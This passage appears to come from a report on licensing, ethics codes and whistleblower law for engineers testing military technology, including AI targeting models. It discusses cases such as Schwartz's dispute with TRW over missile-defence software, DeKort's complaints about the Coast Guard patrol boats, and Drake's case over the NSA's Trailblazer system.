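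Liability was another concern. American courts had rejected malpractice suits against software engineers because theirs was not a licensed profession. Licensed engineers would probably have to buy insurance, which in some professions cost as much as $50,000 a year. Knight and Leveson feared that juries and insurers would then decide what counted as good practice, and that an engineer might have to choose between the method an insurer preferred and a safer one.

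A national licence exam in software engineering opened in 2013. NSPE, two IEEE organisations and the Texas board had developed it, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NCEES, the council that runs engineering exams for the state boards, counted 81 candidates in the first five sittings, or about 16 a year. Under its rules, NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates over two sittings, and it ended this one after April 2019. The count of 81 seems to exclude the 2018 sitting, for which 19 people had registered, and the 2019 sitting, so the final total was probably somewhat higher.

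These numbers are little evidence of whether licensing would make software safer, because hardly anyone needed the licence to work, as Knight and Leveson had predicted. Legislatures could repeal the exemptions, so the exemptions alone are a weak reason to reject licensing. The task force's objection that it found no agreed and comprehensive body of knowledge for safety-critical software is harder to answer, and methods for testing machine learning are newer still. Unless the profession had agreed how many vehicles to test in snow, a board would struggle to punish a tester who tested 200 instead of 2,000, though it could punish one who invented a winter error rate.

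### Canada and Britain

Canada's provinces and territories license engineers too, and software engineers can qualify. In *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada*, the computer scientist David Parnas (2002) argued that because software had replaced mechanical and electrical components in medical devices, factories and aircraft, the reasons for licensing the designers of those components applied equally to the people who wrote the software. Canadian employers can still use unlicensed staff for much of this work, and in 2023 Alberta changed its law to let technology workers call themselves software engineers without a licence.

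Britain mainly protects the title "Chartered Engineer". Anyone may work as an engineer, but only people whom a professional institution has assessed and registered may use the title, and the institution can withdraw it for misconduct. A chartered engineer at the Ministry of Defence could say that signing a false report would put the title at risk. But unless the ministry required chartered status for the task, it could ask a colleague without the title to sign.

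### The winter test report under three codes

An engineer without a licence can still follow a code of ethics. Suppose the command plans to use the vehicle model in snow and wants the engineer to delete the test report's statement that nobody has tested it in snow. The codes of the NSPE (last revised in July 2019), the IEEE and the ACM (2018) are relevant to this request and to what may happen afterwards.

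| Question | NSPE | IEEE | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the engineer leave out the snow? | No; reports must include "all relevant and pertinent information" | No; estimates must be "honest and realistic" | No; the appropriate parties must learn of all pertinent limitations |
| What if superiors overrule a warning of danger? | Notify the employer or client, and any other appropriate authority | Promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public | Report the risk; whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders don't act |
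| May the engineer reveal confidential information? | Only with consent, or where the law or the code authorises or requires it | No specific rule | Evidence of a breach of law, internal rules or the code may go to appropriate authorities |

The first answer is the most useful. All three codes rule out the omission, even if it isn't a crime. The NSPE code does so twice, because it also bars statements that omit a material fact. An engineer who can show a manager the relevant clause has a better argument than one who can cite only a personal objection, even if the manager doesn't have to accept it.

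The codes are less clear about what to do when an engineer has reported honestly and an official decides to use the model anyway. An engineer who recommended waiting for winter tests, for example, has been overruled, and lives may be at risk. But the official who accepted the risk may already be the appropriate authority, so the engineer has nobody else to notify. The notification clause matters more if a programme manager has accepted a risk that only the acquisition executive may accept, because the engineer should then tell the executive.

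The NSPE code also forbids engineers to sign plans or specifications that don't conform to "applicable engineering standards". If the employer insists, the engineer must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. An engineer could cite MIL-STD-882E to challenge a false hazard rating, but that standard doesn't specify how many vehicles to test in snow.

The codes also differ on whom they protect. NSPE and IEEE members must put the safety of "the public" first, but neither code specifies whether that includes truck drivers in a foreign country. The ACM code treats all people as stakeholders, so it covers the drivers. It also requires anyone responsible for intentional harm to make sure the harm is ethically justified. An ACM member would therefore have to consider the intended strikes on military vehicles as well as the mistaken strikes.

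Only the ACM's code has a clause on machine learning. It requires "extraordinary care" with the risks and, where nobody can reliably predict future risks, frequent reassessment as a condition of using the system. This could allow the command to have the vehicle model in three weeks, provided someone measured its errors from the first snowfall and the command was prepared to withdraw it. However, the clause doesn't define "frequent", and a busy unit could easily put off the first check until spring.

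None of the codes can make it legal to reveal classified information. The ACM illustrates a milder version of the problem in a fictional *Case Study*. Q Industries, a defence contractor, agrees to add lethal weapons to its autonomous vehicles. Several engineers resign and plan to speak publicly, and the company sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements. The ACM concludes that the engineers are justified in speaking, that the lawsuit is also justified, and that the engineers must accept the consequences.

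The ACM's penalties are light. Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision, told Xconomy in *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that the ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous code, but that "it didn't happen a lot". Engineers can work without belonging to the ACM, so expulsion would threaten their reputations more than their careers. IEEE members also promise not to retaliate against people who report violations. A supervisor in the IEEE who punished an engineer for reporting one would break that promise, but the IEEE couldn't reinstate an engineer who had been fired.

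### Case 82-5 and the right to persist

The codes require engineers to warn of dangers. In Case 82-5, NSPE's ethics board considered the separate question of how long engineers must keep raising an objection that management has rejected.

An engineer at a large company with defence contracts reviewed the work of subcontractors. He told his superiors in a series of memos that one subcontractor's plans would cause excessive costs and delays, and that the company should make the subcontractor redesign the work. Management disagreed and put a critical memo in his file, then placed him on three months' probation and warned that he would lose his job if his performance didn't improve. He kept objecting and asked the board whether he had a duty to object or only a right to.

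The board decided that he had an ethical right to persist and to report his concerns to the proper authority, but no duty to do either. He could therefore give up or carry on without breaching the code, and the choice was a matter for his conscience.

The board reached this decision because he had complained about waste and had not alleged any danger. Engineers must withdraw from a project and report it to the authorities when it endangers the public. The board could have dismissed his question because it didn't concern safety, but considered it because it thought that heavy defence spending affected the public's welfare. In an earlier case about the redesign of a commercial product that posed no danger, the board had found that engineers had no ethical grounds to question management's business decision.

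By this reasoning, an engineer who finds that the vehicle model will probably lead to strikes on civilian trucks must report the danger, but one who merely thinks the model is poor value may drop the matter or keep objecting. The missing winter tests are harder to classify, because the error rate in snow may be no worse than in clear weather. In a 1965 case, the board held that engineers who believed a product was unsafe could refuse to work on it for as long as they held that belief, and it did not require them to prove the danger first. That supports a right to refuse work because of sincere doubts about safety, but a duty to report probably requires some evidence that the model makes more errors in snow.

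A right in this sense is only a moral permission. The NSPE board told the engineer in Case 82-5 that a whistleblower "may well have to pay the price of loss of employment", and it made no finding against the company. In the munitions equipment case, it said the engineer would probably have to resign if the firm couldn't offer other work. Neither engineer could have used the board's opinion to keep their job.

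### Complaints against military psychologists

Advocates of licensing might reply that codes are weak because nobody enforces them, and that a board with legal powers would give dissenters something to rely on. The psychologists who served in interrogations after 2001 are a test of this argument, because they held state licences that a board could revoke, and other psychologists asked the boards to act.

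Trudy Bond, a psychologist in Ohio, complained to Louisiana's licensing board in February 2008 about Larry James, a retired Army colonel who held a Louisiana licence. James had been chief psychologist with the team that advised interrogators at Guantanamo Bay in early 2003, and at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq in 2004, according to Reutter's *Military Psychologist Implicated in Abusive Interrogations*. Bond alleged that James had breached professional standards in the treatment of detainees. The board did not discipline him, and Bond went to court for a full investigation and a hearing.

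Bond lost on appeal in June 2010. Judge Downing (2010), in *Dr. Trudy Bond VS Louisiana State Board of Examiners of Psychologists*, wrote that no law required the board to reach a decision, so the court had nothing to review. Bond also had no more personal stake than any other citizen, since she had not treated any of the detainees. The judge accepted that she might have a professional duty to report a colleague, but this gave her no right to make the board act.

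The court never ruled on what James had done, and accounts of the board's conduct differed. The judge said the board had investigated and then taken no action, but according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Louisiana Court of Appeal Hears Case on Guantanamo Psychologist* (2010), it had failed to investigate.

In July 2010, the Center for Justice and Accountability, a human rights group, filed a complaint against John Leso with New York's Office of Professional Discipline on behalf of the psychologist Steven Reisner. The complaint accused Leso of helping to design and carry out abusive interrogations at Guantanamo. It alleged gross negligence, practice beyond the authorised scope and moral unfitness, among other violations. Three weeks later, the office replied that it had no jurisdiction because, in its view, Leso's work there was not the practice of psychology under New York law.

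Reisner sued, arguing that state law gave him a right to have his complaint investigated. Judge Saliann Scarpulla described the issue as whether a citizen could use the courts to have a licensed professional disciplined for work done "on behalf of the United States military". She dismissed the case in August 2011 because Reisner had suffered no injury of his own. New York law requires a person who sues to have suffered harm different from that of the community in general, according to the opinion on FindLaw.

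#### Secrecy or weak boards

These outcomes could mean that licensing fails when the work is secret. State boards have few if any investigators with security clearances, and they can't easily compel the Defense Department to hand over files. Unlike Bond and Reisner, the detainees had been personally injured, but they were in military custody and would have struggled to file a complaint with a state office.

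The decisions point more towards weak boards. The New York office rejected the complaint over jurisdiction and did not say that it had tried and failed to obtain evidence. *Reisner Leso NY Complaint* already drew on material from the CIA and the Defense Department. In Louisiana, the law let the board close a case without a decision and gave other psychologists no way to challenge the closure. A legislature could change both rules by making boards investigate serious complaints, give reasons and allow an appeal.

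A stronger board would still have needed a clear standard. A psychologist facing discipline in 2010, five years before the Hoffman report, could have said that the American Psychological Association allowed the work. A stronger board would also have run into secrecy when it asked for files that were still classified, so both explanations may be partly right.

The complaints concerned psychologists who had allegedly taken part in abuse, so they are only indirect evidence about protection for people who refuse. A dissenter can use the threat of losing a licence only if it is believable, and a psychologist who told a commander in 2011 "I could lose my licence for this" would have struggled to name anyone who had.

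A licensing law for safety engineers would face the same difficulty over who could complain. Suppose an engineer deletes the sentence about snow from a report, and a strike later kills the driver of a civilian truck. The driver's family probably won't learn that an AI model flagged the truck. A colleague who saw the original report may know what happened, but under the Louisiana ruling that colleague would have no more right than any other citizen to challenge the board's inaction. Legislators could give colleagues that right and appoint board members with security clearances. But the government would then decide who could see the evidence against an engineer who had signed the report its officials wanted.

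## Whistleblowing about defence technology

An employee who sees that someone has deleted a sentence about snow from a test report can report the deletion to an inspector general or to Congress, but can't make a licensing board act. If the employer retaliates, the employee's legal protection depends on what the employee alleged, who received the allegation and who the employer is.

### Protected disclosures, dissent and leaks

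A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger, made to a recipient the law allows, for which the law forbids retaliation. The statute for defence contractors' staff, section 4701 in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, is fairly typical. It covers breaches of law or regulation related to a contract, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Employees must reasonably believe their information is evidence of one of these, but they don't have to be right.

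When judges interpret the civil service law's phrase about danger, they consider how likely, how imminent and how serious the harm is. If an engineer reports only that nobody has tested the vehicle model in snow, a judge may find the danger too uncertain. The claim is stronger if the engineer can show that a unit will use the model in snow within three weeks and that its analysts have 20 seconds to review each flag. It is unclear whether "public" in the law includes truck drivers in a foreign country.

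Internal dissent means arguing within an organisation against one of its decisions, as Colonel James Burton did when he campaigned in the Pentagon for realistic tests of an armoured vehicle. A dissenter may be right without alleging any wrongdoing. The civil service law does not count disagreements about lawful policy decisions as protected disclosures, unless the employee reasonably believes that they reveal one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger. If an official reads an accurate report and accepts the winter risk, an engineer who objects to a supervisor is probably only dissenting. If someone has falsified the report, however, the engineer can make a protected disclosure by telling the same supervisor.

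Reporting problems is a safety engineer's job, which can affect their legal protection as a whistleblower. Civil servants are still protected when they report wrongdoing in the normal course of their duties, but those whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must meet a stricter standard of proof. A test engineer could argue that the stricter standard doesn't apply to them because they look for hazards rather than wrongdoing.

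A leak is a disclosure of information to an outsider, usually a journalist, without the organisation's permission. Some leaks are legally protected. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off some long flights to save money. His agency later fired him for revealing sensitive security information. In 2015 the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the civil service law could protect him, because a regulation, not a statute, had banned the disclosure.

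MacLean's information was unclassified. A civil servant who gives a journalist classified information has no such protection and may be committing a crime, however serious the wrongdoing it exposes. The Espionage Act, the main law against such leaks, has no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

Britain's whistleblowing law doesn't cover the armed forces or the staff of the intelligence services. It covers civilians at the Ministry of Defence and at contractors, but not if making the disclosure is an offence. This excludes most unauthorised disclosures of information covered by the Official Secrets Act.

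### Protection for each kind of employment

| Position | Statute | Permitted recipients | Remedy | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service members | 10 USC 1034 | Chain of command, inspectors general, members of Congress, military investigators and auditors | An inspector general investigates; the service can reverse the reprisal and correct the member's records | No right to sue for damages |
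| Civil servants | Whistleblower Protection Act, 5 USC 2302 | Almost anyone, if the information is unclassified and no statute bars its release; otherwise mainly inspectors general, the Special Counsel and, within limits, Congress | The Special Counsel can seek correction; an appeals board can order reinstatement, back pay and damages | Excludes intelligence agencies and policy posts |
| Defence contractors' staff | 10 USC 4701 | Congress, inspectors general, GAO, contract officials, law enforcement, courts, company staff who handle misconduct | The agency head can order reinstatement and back pay; the employee may later sue | Excludes intelligence work; the press is not a permitted recipient |
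| Intelligence staff and contractors | 50 USC 3234, 3236 and 3341 | Supervisors, agency heads, inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence, congressional intelligence committees | Review within the agency, then by a panel of inspectors general | Almost no access to courts |
| AI company staff | California's SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues | A lawsuit for an injunction and legal fees | Covers mainly catastrophic risks; excludes lawful federal activity |

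The contractors' statute gives the strongest remedy on paper. An engineer has three years to complain to the Defense Department's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then has 30 days to order or refuse a remedy. If the agency refuses or misses the deadline, the engineer can sue the company before a jury. If the investigation gets the longest extension the statute allows, the engineer could wait 390 days before going to court.

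According to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026), a federal court in Hawaii let an IT specialist proceed in April 2026 with a claim that BAE Systems had fired him after he reported a security manager for improperly selling company equipment. The court decided only that his allegations were sufficient for the case to continue.

A company manager is on the list of recipients only if that manager is responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. A Defense Department employee must be responsible for overseeing or managing the contract, which may exclude the commander who will use the product. An engineer who warns only a line manager and that commander might therefore not have told anyone on the list.

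#### AI company staff

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects employees of large AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports of breaches of the act, or of a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The act limits that term to certain hazards that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A model that leads to a mistaken strike on one civilian truck would almost certainly not qualify.

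Section 4701 protects employees of defence contractors and grant recipients, so staff at an AI company with a defence contract can use it. Their position is less certain if the company works under an "other transaction" agreement, because the statute doesn't mention these. Such agreements are more flexible than ordinary procurement contracts, and the department uses them for prototypes. OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement was one.

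A broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

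### Changes to inspectors general and the civil service

On 30 September 2025, Hegseth ordered changes to how the armed forces handle complaints to inspectors general. Investigators must assess within seven days whether a complaint is credible and dismiss it if it isn't, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Orders IG Overhaul Sparks Oversight Alarm*. They must also track people who complain repeatedly. His memo requires inspectors general to identify complainants instead of letting them stay anonymous, according to Daily Herald's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog*. Task & Purpose reported that it also calls for using AI in the seven-day assessment.

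Hegseth said the system had been "weaponized" in favour of "complainers, ideologues and poor performers". Some current and former officials told Reuters that people do use complaints to settle scores, and an unfounded complaint can delay a promotion or retirement. Officials who spoke to Reuters knew of no earlier deadline for evaluating complaints. But House Oversight Democrats' *Letter to Pete Hegseth* objected that the new deadline conflicts with a 60-day requirement for reviewing complaints of reprisal, and that the new reporting structure would create conditions for retaliation and destruction of evidence.

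A seven-day limit is a particular problem for technical complaints. An investigator can quickly understand an allegation that a manager sold a company laptop, but to judge whether someone wrongly changed a hazard from "probable" to "remote", the investigator has to find the test data, learn how the risk matrix works and talk to people who know the system. An engineer can make the allegation easier to check by attaching both versions of the report and marking the change.

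Civil servants in policy posts have lost more protections. In February 2026 the government's personnel office completed the rules for Schedule Policy/Career, a category for career staff whose posts influence policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that these employees can't appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears most civil servants' appeals. The law that lets the independent Office of Special Counsel investigate retaliation also excludes them. Their complaints of retaliation go to their own agency's general counsel, according to Defense One (2026).

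Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* that President Trump had signed an order on 3 June placing posts in the new Schedule Policy/Career category. The order affects about 8,000 employees, and the Defense Department is reclassifying more posts than any other agency. But about 97% of all the reclassified posts are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the general civil service pay scale, according to FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*. Most engineers who check hazard analyses are therefore probably too junior to be reclassified, but the officials who would have to defend their findings may be senior enough.

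The Office of Personnel Management says that retaliation against employees in the Schedule Policy/Career category is still forbidden and that agencies will enforce the ban. It defends the category as a way to hold people who influence policy accountable. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career* that protection is "merely symbolic" if no independent body enforces it. An agency's lawyers can investigate a complaint honestly, but they also defend the agency if the employee sues. Unions have challenged the new category in court.

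The administration has separately argued that the Constitution lets the president dismiss civil servants despite the statutory limits. Judge Jesse Furman, in New York, rejected this argument in October (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). The full federal appeals court that reviews most civil service cases had agreed in June to hear a similar dispute about immigration judges (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). If the administration wins, engineers could have much weaker statutory protection from dismissal, even in posts outside the new category.

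### When the punishment is a lost clearance

Losing a security clearance can force a whistleblower out of secret work without a dismissal, and courts rarely examine the reasons.

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a Navy base in Washington state that serviced Trident submarines. In 1983 the Navy denied him a clearance because of past convictions and a history of drinking, then dismissed him because he couldn't do the job without one. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the Navy's reasons for the denial. The board could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had followed its procedures, and whether Egan could have transferred to other work.

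The Court reasoned that granting a clearance means predicting whether a person will ever betray secrets, and that an outside board has neither the expertise nor the responsibility to do this. It wrote that clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials". This rule is sensible when the doubt is about loyalty or blackmail, but it also makes suspending a clearance a convenient way to retaliate, because the person who suspends it doesn't have to prove misconduct.

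Lower courts have applied the Egan ruling, which did not involve whistleblowing, to employees who said they lost their clearances for reporting wrongdoing. Congress banned this kind of retaliation in 2014 and created a right of appeal within the agency. President Obama had created a further appeal, to a panel of inspectors general, by directive in 2012, and Congress put it into law in December 2019. The panel can recommend a remedy, which the agency must consider, but the employee generally can't take the case to court. The D.C. Circuit allows a narrow exception under civil rights law for claims that colleagues knowingly gave security officials false information.

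Courts have more room to enforce an agency's procedures. A divided appeals court upheld an order requiring the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to let fired officers appeal their dismissals, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. The agencies had fired the officers over their diversity and accessibility assignments, not for whistleblowing, and a right to appeal doesn't guarantee reinstatement.

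Section 4701 forbids a contractor to punish a whistleblower, even at a Defense Department official's request, unless the official has authority to give the contractor a binding order and does so. If the government orders a contractor to take an engineer off a classified contract, the contractor can argue that it had no choice. The engineer would then have to challenge the government's decision about access, which *Egan* makes very difficult.

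### When the evidence is a state secret

The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if revealing it would endanger national security. The head of the department that controls the information must personally consider the matter and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing a secret, sometimes without seeing the evidence. If the rest of the evidence is enough, the case continues. The judge may dismiss it if the plaintiff can't prove the claim without the secret, if the defendant would need the secret for a valid defence, or if any trial would risk revealing it.

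The leading case on the state secrets privilege, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from the crash of an Air Force B-29 carrying secret electronic equipment near Waycross, Georgia, in October 1948. Three civilian engineers on board died, and their widows sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The widows settled for less than they had won at trial.

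The Air Force later declassified the report, and a daughter of one of the engineers found it in 2000. It described an engine fire and the lack of heat shields that the Air Force's own instructions required, but gave no technical details of the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, but an appeals court refused in 2005 on the grounds that even facts about how a B-29 worked might have helped an enemy in 1953. That may be true, but the secrecy also hid a maintenance failure from the people it had harmed.

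A safety engineer's best evidence of a flaw is often the most sensitive. Test data showing that a vehicle-detection model fails in snow, for example, would help an enemy hide its vehicles in winter. The government can have an excellent reason to keep the data secret and still benefit because the engineer cannot use it to prove the flaw.

### Nira Schwartz and the missile-defence software

Schwartz, a physicist with expertise in computer image analysis, joined the contractor TRW in California in September 1995, ten years after David Parnas resigned from a panel on missile-defence software. TRW was writing software for a prototype "kill vehicle" that Boeing was developing to collide with a nuclear warhead in space. An attacker can release balloons and other decoys alongside the warhead, and from a distance they all appeared to the vehicle's infrared sensor as points of light. To pick out the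 warhead, the software measured features of each signal and compared them with stored descriptions of the expected objects.

Schwartz tested one method of extracting these features and told her superiors that it could not reliably separate warheads from decoys. She later said that TRW had promised a success rate above 95%, but that she had measured 5% to 15% in her tests. TRW dismissed her in early 1996 after about six months. TRW denied misleading the government and said that the method she criticised was not in the software it planned to fly.

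In April 1996 she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a contractor on the government's behalf for defrauding it. A whistleblower who wins receives up to 30% of the money recovered. The reward encourages people to take the risk, but it also creates a conflict of interest, which was a fair reason to check her claims independently.

#### The data from the 1997 flight

On 24 June 1997 a Boeing sensor flew past a mock warhead and nine decoys in a test that did not include an attempted intercept. The contractors later ran TRW's software on the recorded data and reported that it had picked out the warhead. Schwartz and Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accused the contractors of selecting the data to produce this success.

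The reported success was based on only part of the sensor's data. Postol argued that the excluded data would have shown the software failing. The sensor had not cooled to its intended temperature, which affected its readings, and the contractors said they had technical reasons for their choices. Both explanations could be partly true. Testers may discard readings from a broken sensor, but they have to show that they chose which readings to discard based on the fault and not on the software's score. A sensor may also overheat in a real attack.

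The same choice can arise with drone footage. Suppose testers have film of 9,900 civilian vehicles, one in ten of them in snow, and the model wrongly flags 2% of the vehicles in clear weather and 5% of those in snow. The overall error rate is 2.3%. If the testers drop the snow footage because it is blurred, the reported rate falls only slightly, to 2%, but a unit that works in snow will encounter a rate of 5%.

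#### What investigators found

A panel of scientists from federally funded laboratories reviewed the software for the Defense Department. It found weaknesses but concluded that the software was well designed and worked properly, provided the objects looked roughly as Boeing expected. That condition was important because an enemy chooses its own decoys. The Justice Department declined to join Schwartz's lawsuit in 1999.

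GAO examined the dispute in 2002 and found that the contractors had disclosed the test's main results and limitations to the government in reports written between August 1997 and April 1998, which weakens the accusation of fraud. But it also found that the panel had relied on data the contractors had processed and had not analysed the raw data. The panel therefore could not determine whether the software had identified the warhead in that flight.

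The government then claimed the state secrets privilege, and a judge dismissed Schwartz's lawsuit in 2003. No court decided whether TRW had committed fraud. The secrecy claim was a serious one, because details of how a kill vehicle recognises a decoy would help an attacker. By 2003 the department had chosen a rival kill vehicle from Raytheon, which was not based on TRW's software. Schwartz had lost her job and received nothing from the suit.

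### Michael DeKort and the patrol boats

DeKort was a lead systems engineer at Lockheed Martin, which was fitting communications and surveillance equipment to Coast Guard patrol boats that another contractor was lengthening from 110 to 123 feet. The work was part of Deepwater, a $24 billion modernisation programme. His complaints were specific:

- the cameras left blind spots around the boat
- some equipment mounted outside could not withstand the required weather
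- some cables would give off dangerous smoke in a fire
- cables carrying secret communications lacked adequate shielding

He raised these problems with his managers, then took them as high as the company's chief executive. He also approached the Coast Guard, an inspector general and members of Congress. In August 2006, unhappy with the response, he described the faults in a ten-minute YouTube video. Lockheed laid him off within days but said the video was not the reason. It also said it had investigated his claims and found no merit in them.

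The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard, confirmed in a report early in 2007 that Lockheed had not installed the low-smoke cables the contract required, and that some exterior equipment either failed the environmental standards or had never undergone the necessary tests. On DeKort's other two points, the inspector general found that the boats technically complied. The cameras left blind spots around the boat, as DeKort had said, but the Coast Guard had decided that they met the contract's general requirement.

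The Coast Guard took all eight converted boats out of service in November 2006 because their hulls were buckling and cracking, and it never returned them. DeKort's complaints had little to do with the hulls, so their failure is weak evidence that he was right about the electronics. In 2015 Bollinger, the shipyard that had lengthened the boats, paid $8.5 million to settle the government's claim that it had misrepresented the strength of the hulls.

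DeKort testified to Congress in 2007, and the following year a society within the IEEE gave him an award for service in the public interest. He also sued under the False Claims Act but never won a judgment against the companies. He continued his career outside Lockheed.

DeKort's YouTube video brought attention that several years of internal complaints had not, but section 4701 does not list YouTube as a recipient of protected disclosures. Under the current statute, he would have a much stronger claim to protection for his earlier reports to Congress and the inspector general. An engineer who made a similar video about a classified targeting model could go to prison.

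### Thomas Drake and Trailblazer

In the late 1990s, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was collecting more digital traffic than its analysts could handle. A small agency team built ThinThread, a system that sorted the traffic and kept Americans' identities encrypted unless a court allowed analysts to see them. The agency's leaders instead chose Trailblazer, a much larger system that outside contractors would build. It eventually cost more than $1 billion.

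Drake became a senior official at the agency in 2001. He told his superiors and congressional investigators that Trailblazer was wasteful and that ThinThread would work better and protect privacy. In September 2002 three former agency employees and a congressional staff member complained to the Defense Department's inspector general, and Drake gave the investigators information.

General Michael Hayden, who directed the agency, answered that ThinThread could not have handled the agency's full volume of traffic and that its lawyers had doubted it was legal. These were serious objections, since a system that works in a trial can fail with much more data. But the inspector general's December 2004 report largely supported the complaint, finding that the agency was using resources inefficiently on a system that could not fully exploit the available intelligence. The report stayed classified, and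 the agency ended Trailblazer in 2006.

Drake had meanwhile begun talking to a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*, whose articles described the agency's failures. He said he gave her only unclassified information. In 2007 FBI agents searched his home, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten crimes that carried up to 35 years in prison. Five of the charges were for keeping classified documents, and the rest were for obstruction and false statements. Prosecutors did not charge him with giving the reporter classified information. He said he had kept some of the papers in connection with the inspector general's inquiry.

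The case against Drake collapsed in June 2011, days before the trial. The judge had ruled that prosecutors must reveal more about some of the documents to the jury, and the government decided not to risk disclosing it. Secrecy had ended Schwartz's civil case, but it helped Drake in his criminal one because the prosecution has to prove a crime, which is harder to do when it can't show its evidence. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, exceeding his authorised use of a government computer, and received a year's probation and 240 hours of community service. The judge criticised the government for the long delay between the search and the charges.

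By then Drake had lost his career, his clearance and most of his savings, and was working in an Apple shop. Prosecutors maintained that he had knowingly mishandled secrets, and he admitted to misusing a computer, so his case does not clearly show what happens to people who use only official channels. However, John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues there had exposed the complainants' identities to the Justice Department and destroyed records that mattered to Drake's defence. If Crane is right, using the official channel put the complainants at risk.

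Drake also lacked protections that exist now. A 1998 law gave intelligence staff a way to report concerns to the congressional intelligence committees but no effective remedy for retaliation. President Obama's directive and the later statutes came after Drake's case had ended.

### AI cases and Rhombus Power

So far, no public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to involve a safety engineer making a protected disclosure about a military AI system. The closest case concerns Rhombus Power, a Californian company that sells AI for predicting attacks and other events. POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, an investigation published in October 2026, drew on emails, military assessments, and interviews with former employees and officials.

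Rhombus said its platform had predicted North Korean missile launches, Iranian attacks and clashes on the border between China and India. Its chief executive, Anshu Roy, told Ukraine's defence minister that it had forecast Russia's invasion to within 12 hours. According to the investigation, the company often failed to deliver what it advertised. Staff from at least one military command believed Rhombus was using its relationships with senior leaders to cover up product failures. The company had retired generals and former officials as advisers and won a contract worth up to $200 million.

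Even an accurate list of correct predictions is poor evidence that such a platform works, because a program that warned of an invasion every week would eventually be right. To assess the platform, an engineer would need a dated record of all its forecasts, including false alarms, and of the events it missed. The central question in Schwartz and Postol's dispute with TRW was also whether the company had shown its customers a fair selection of results.

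In the summer of 2026, Douglas Woodall, a former vice president of Rhombus, sued the company, accusing it of failing to report foreign contacts and of mishandling classified information to "falsely inflate" the abilities of products it sold overseas. A Rhombus spokesperson told POGO that an outside law firm had investigated and found no evidence for his allegations. Woodall has a financial interest in winning, and Rhombus had a reason to hire a sympathetic firm, so neither account is strong evidence until the court examines the claims.

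The lack of a publicly known whistleblower among safety engineers doesn't show that military AI has had no serious problems. Most companies' classified deployments are recent, and inspectors general and congressional committees handle many disclosures in private.

### The engineer and the winter report

Suppose the command has deleted the sentence "Nobody has tested this model in snow" from the test report and plans to send the report to the acquisition executive. The engineer refused to sign, and a colleague signed instead. The engineer should first send the original finding to the executive, who may restore the sentence. If the executive reads it and fields the model anyway, the dispute is probably about a lawful decision. If somebody blocks the message, or the executive approves a report known to be false, the engineer has something to disclose.

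An officer can go to a military inspector general, the Defense Department's inspector general or a member of Congress, and nobody may lawfully prevent this unless the communication itself would be unlawful. A complaint to the officer's own service must now pass the seven-day assessment, and investigators will probably record the officer's name. An officer who suffers a reprisal has a year to complain, but the decision stays largely with the armed forces.

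A civil servant has those channels and can also report to the Office of Special Counsel. If its lawyers find a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing, they can require the agency head to investigate and report back. An engineer below the senior grades probably keeps the right to appeal a dismissal, while a supervisor in the new policy category would depend on the agency's general counsel.

A contractor's engineer can report the problem to the official who oversees the contract, the company's own investigators, GAO, the inspector general or Congress. The engineer should allege both the false report and the danger from snow, because a breach of a testing rule is easier to prove than the risk of an accident. That rule may come from Directive 3000.09 if the model is part of a weapon system and nobody has waived the requirement.

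A researcher at an AI company can use the same channels if the company works under an ordinary defence contract or subcontract. If the company works under a prototype agreement, the researcher would need a lawyer's advice before relying on those channels. California's act would offer little help with this model, but the researcher could still use the company's own reporting system.

Contractors' engineers have weaker whistleblower protection when the customer is an intelligence agency. In 2023 the Defense Department moved the part of Maven that analyses imagery to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. A contractor's engineer who discovered a flaw in the model while working for that agency could not use section 4701 and would have to rely on the intelligence statutes. Engineers running the same tests on the same model could therefore have different rights, depending on which agency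 had hired their employer.

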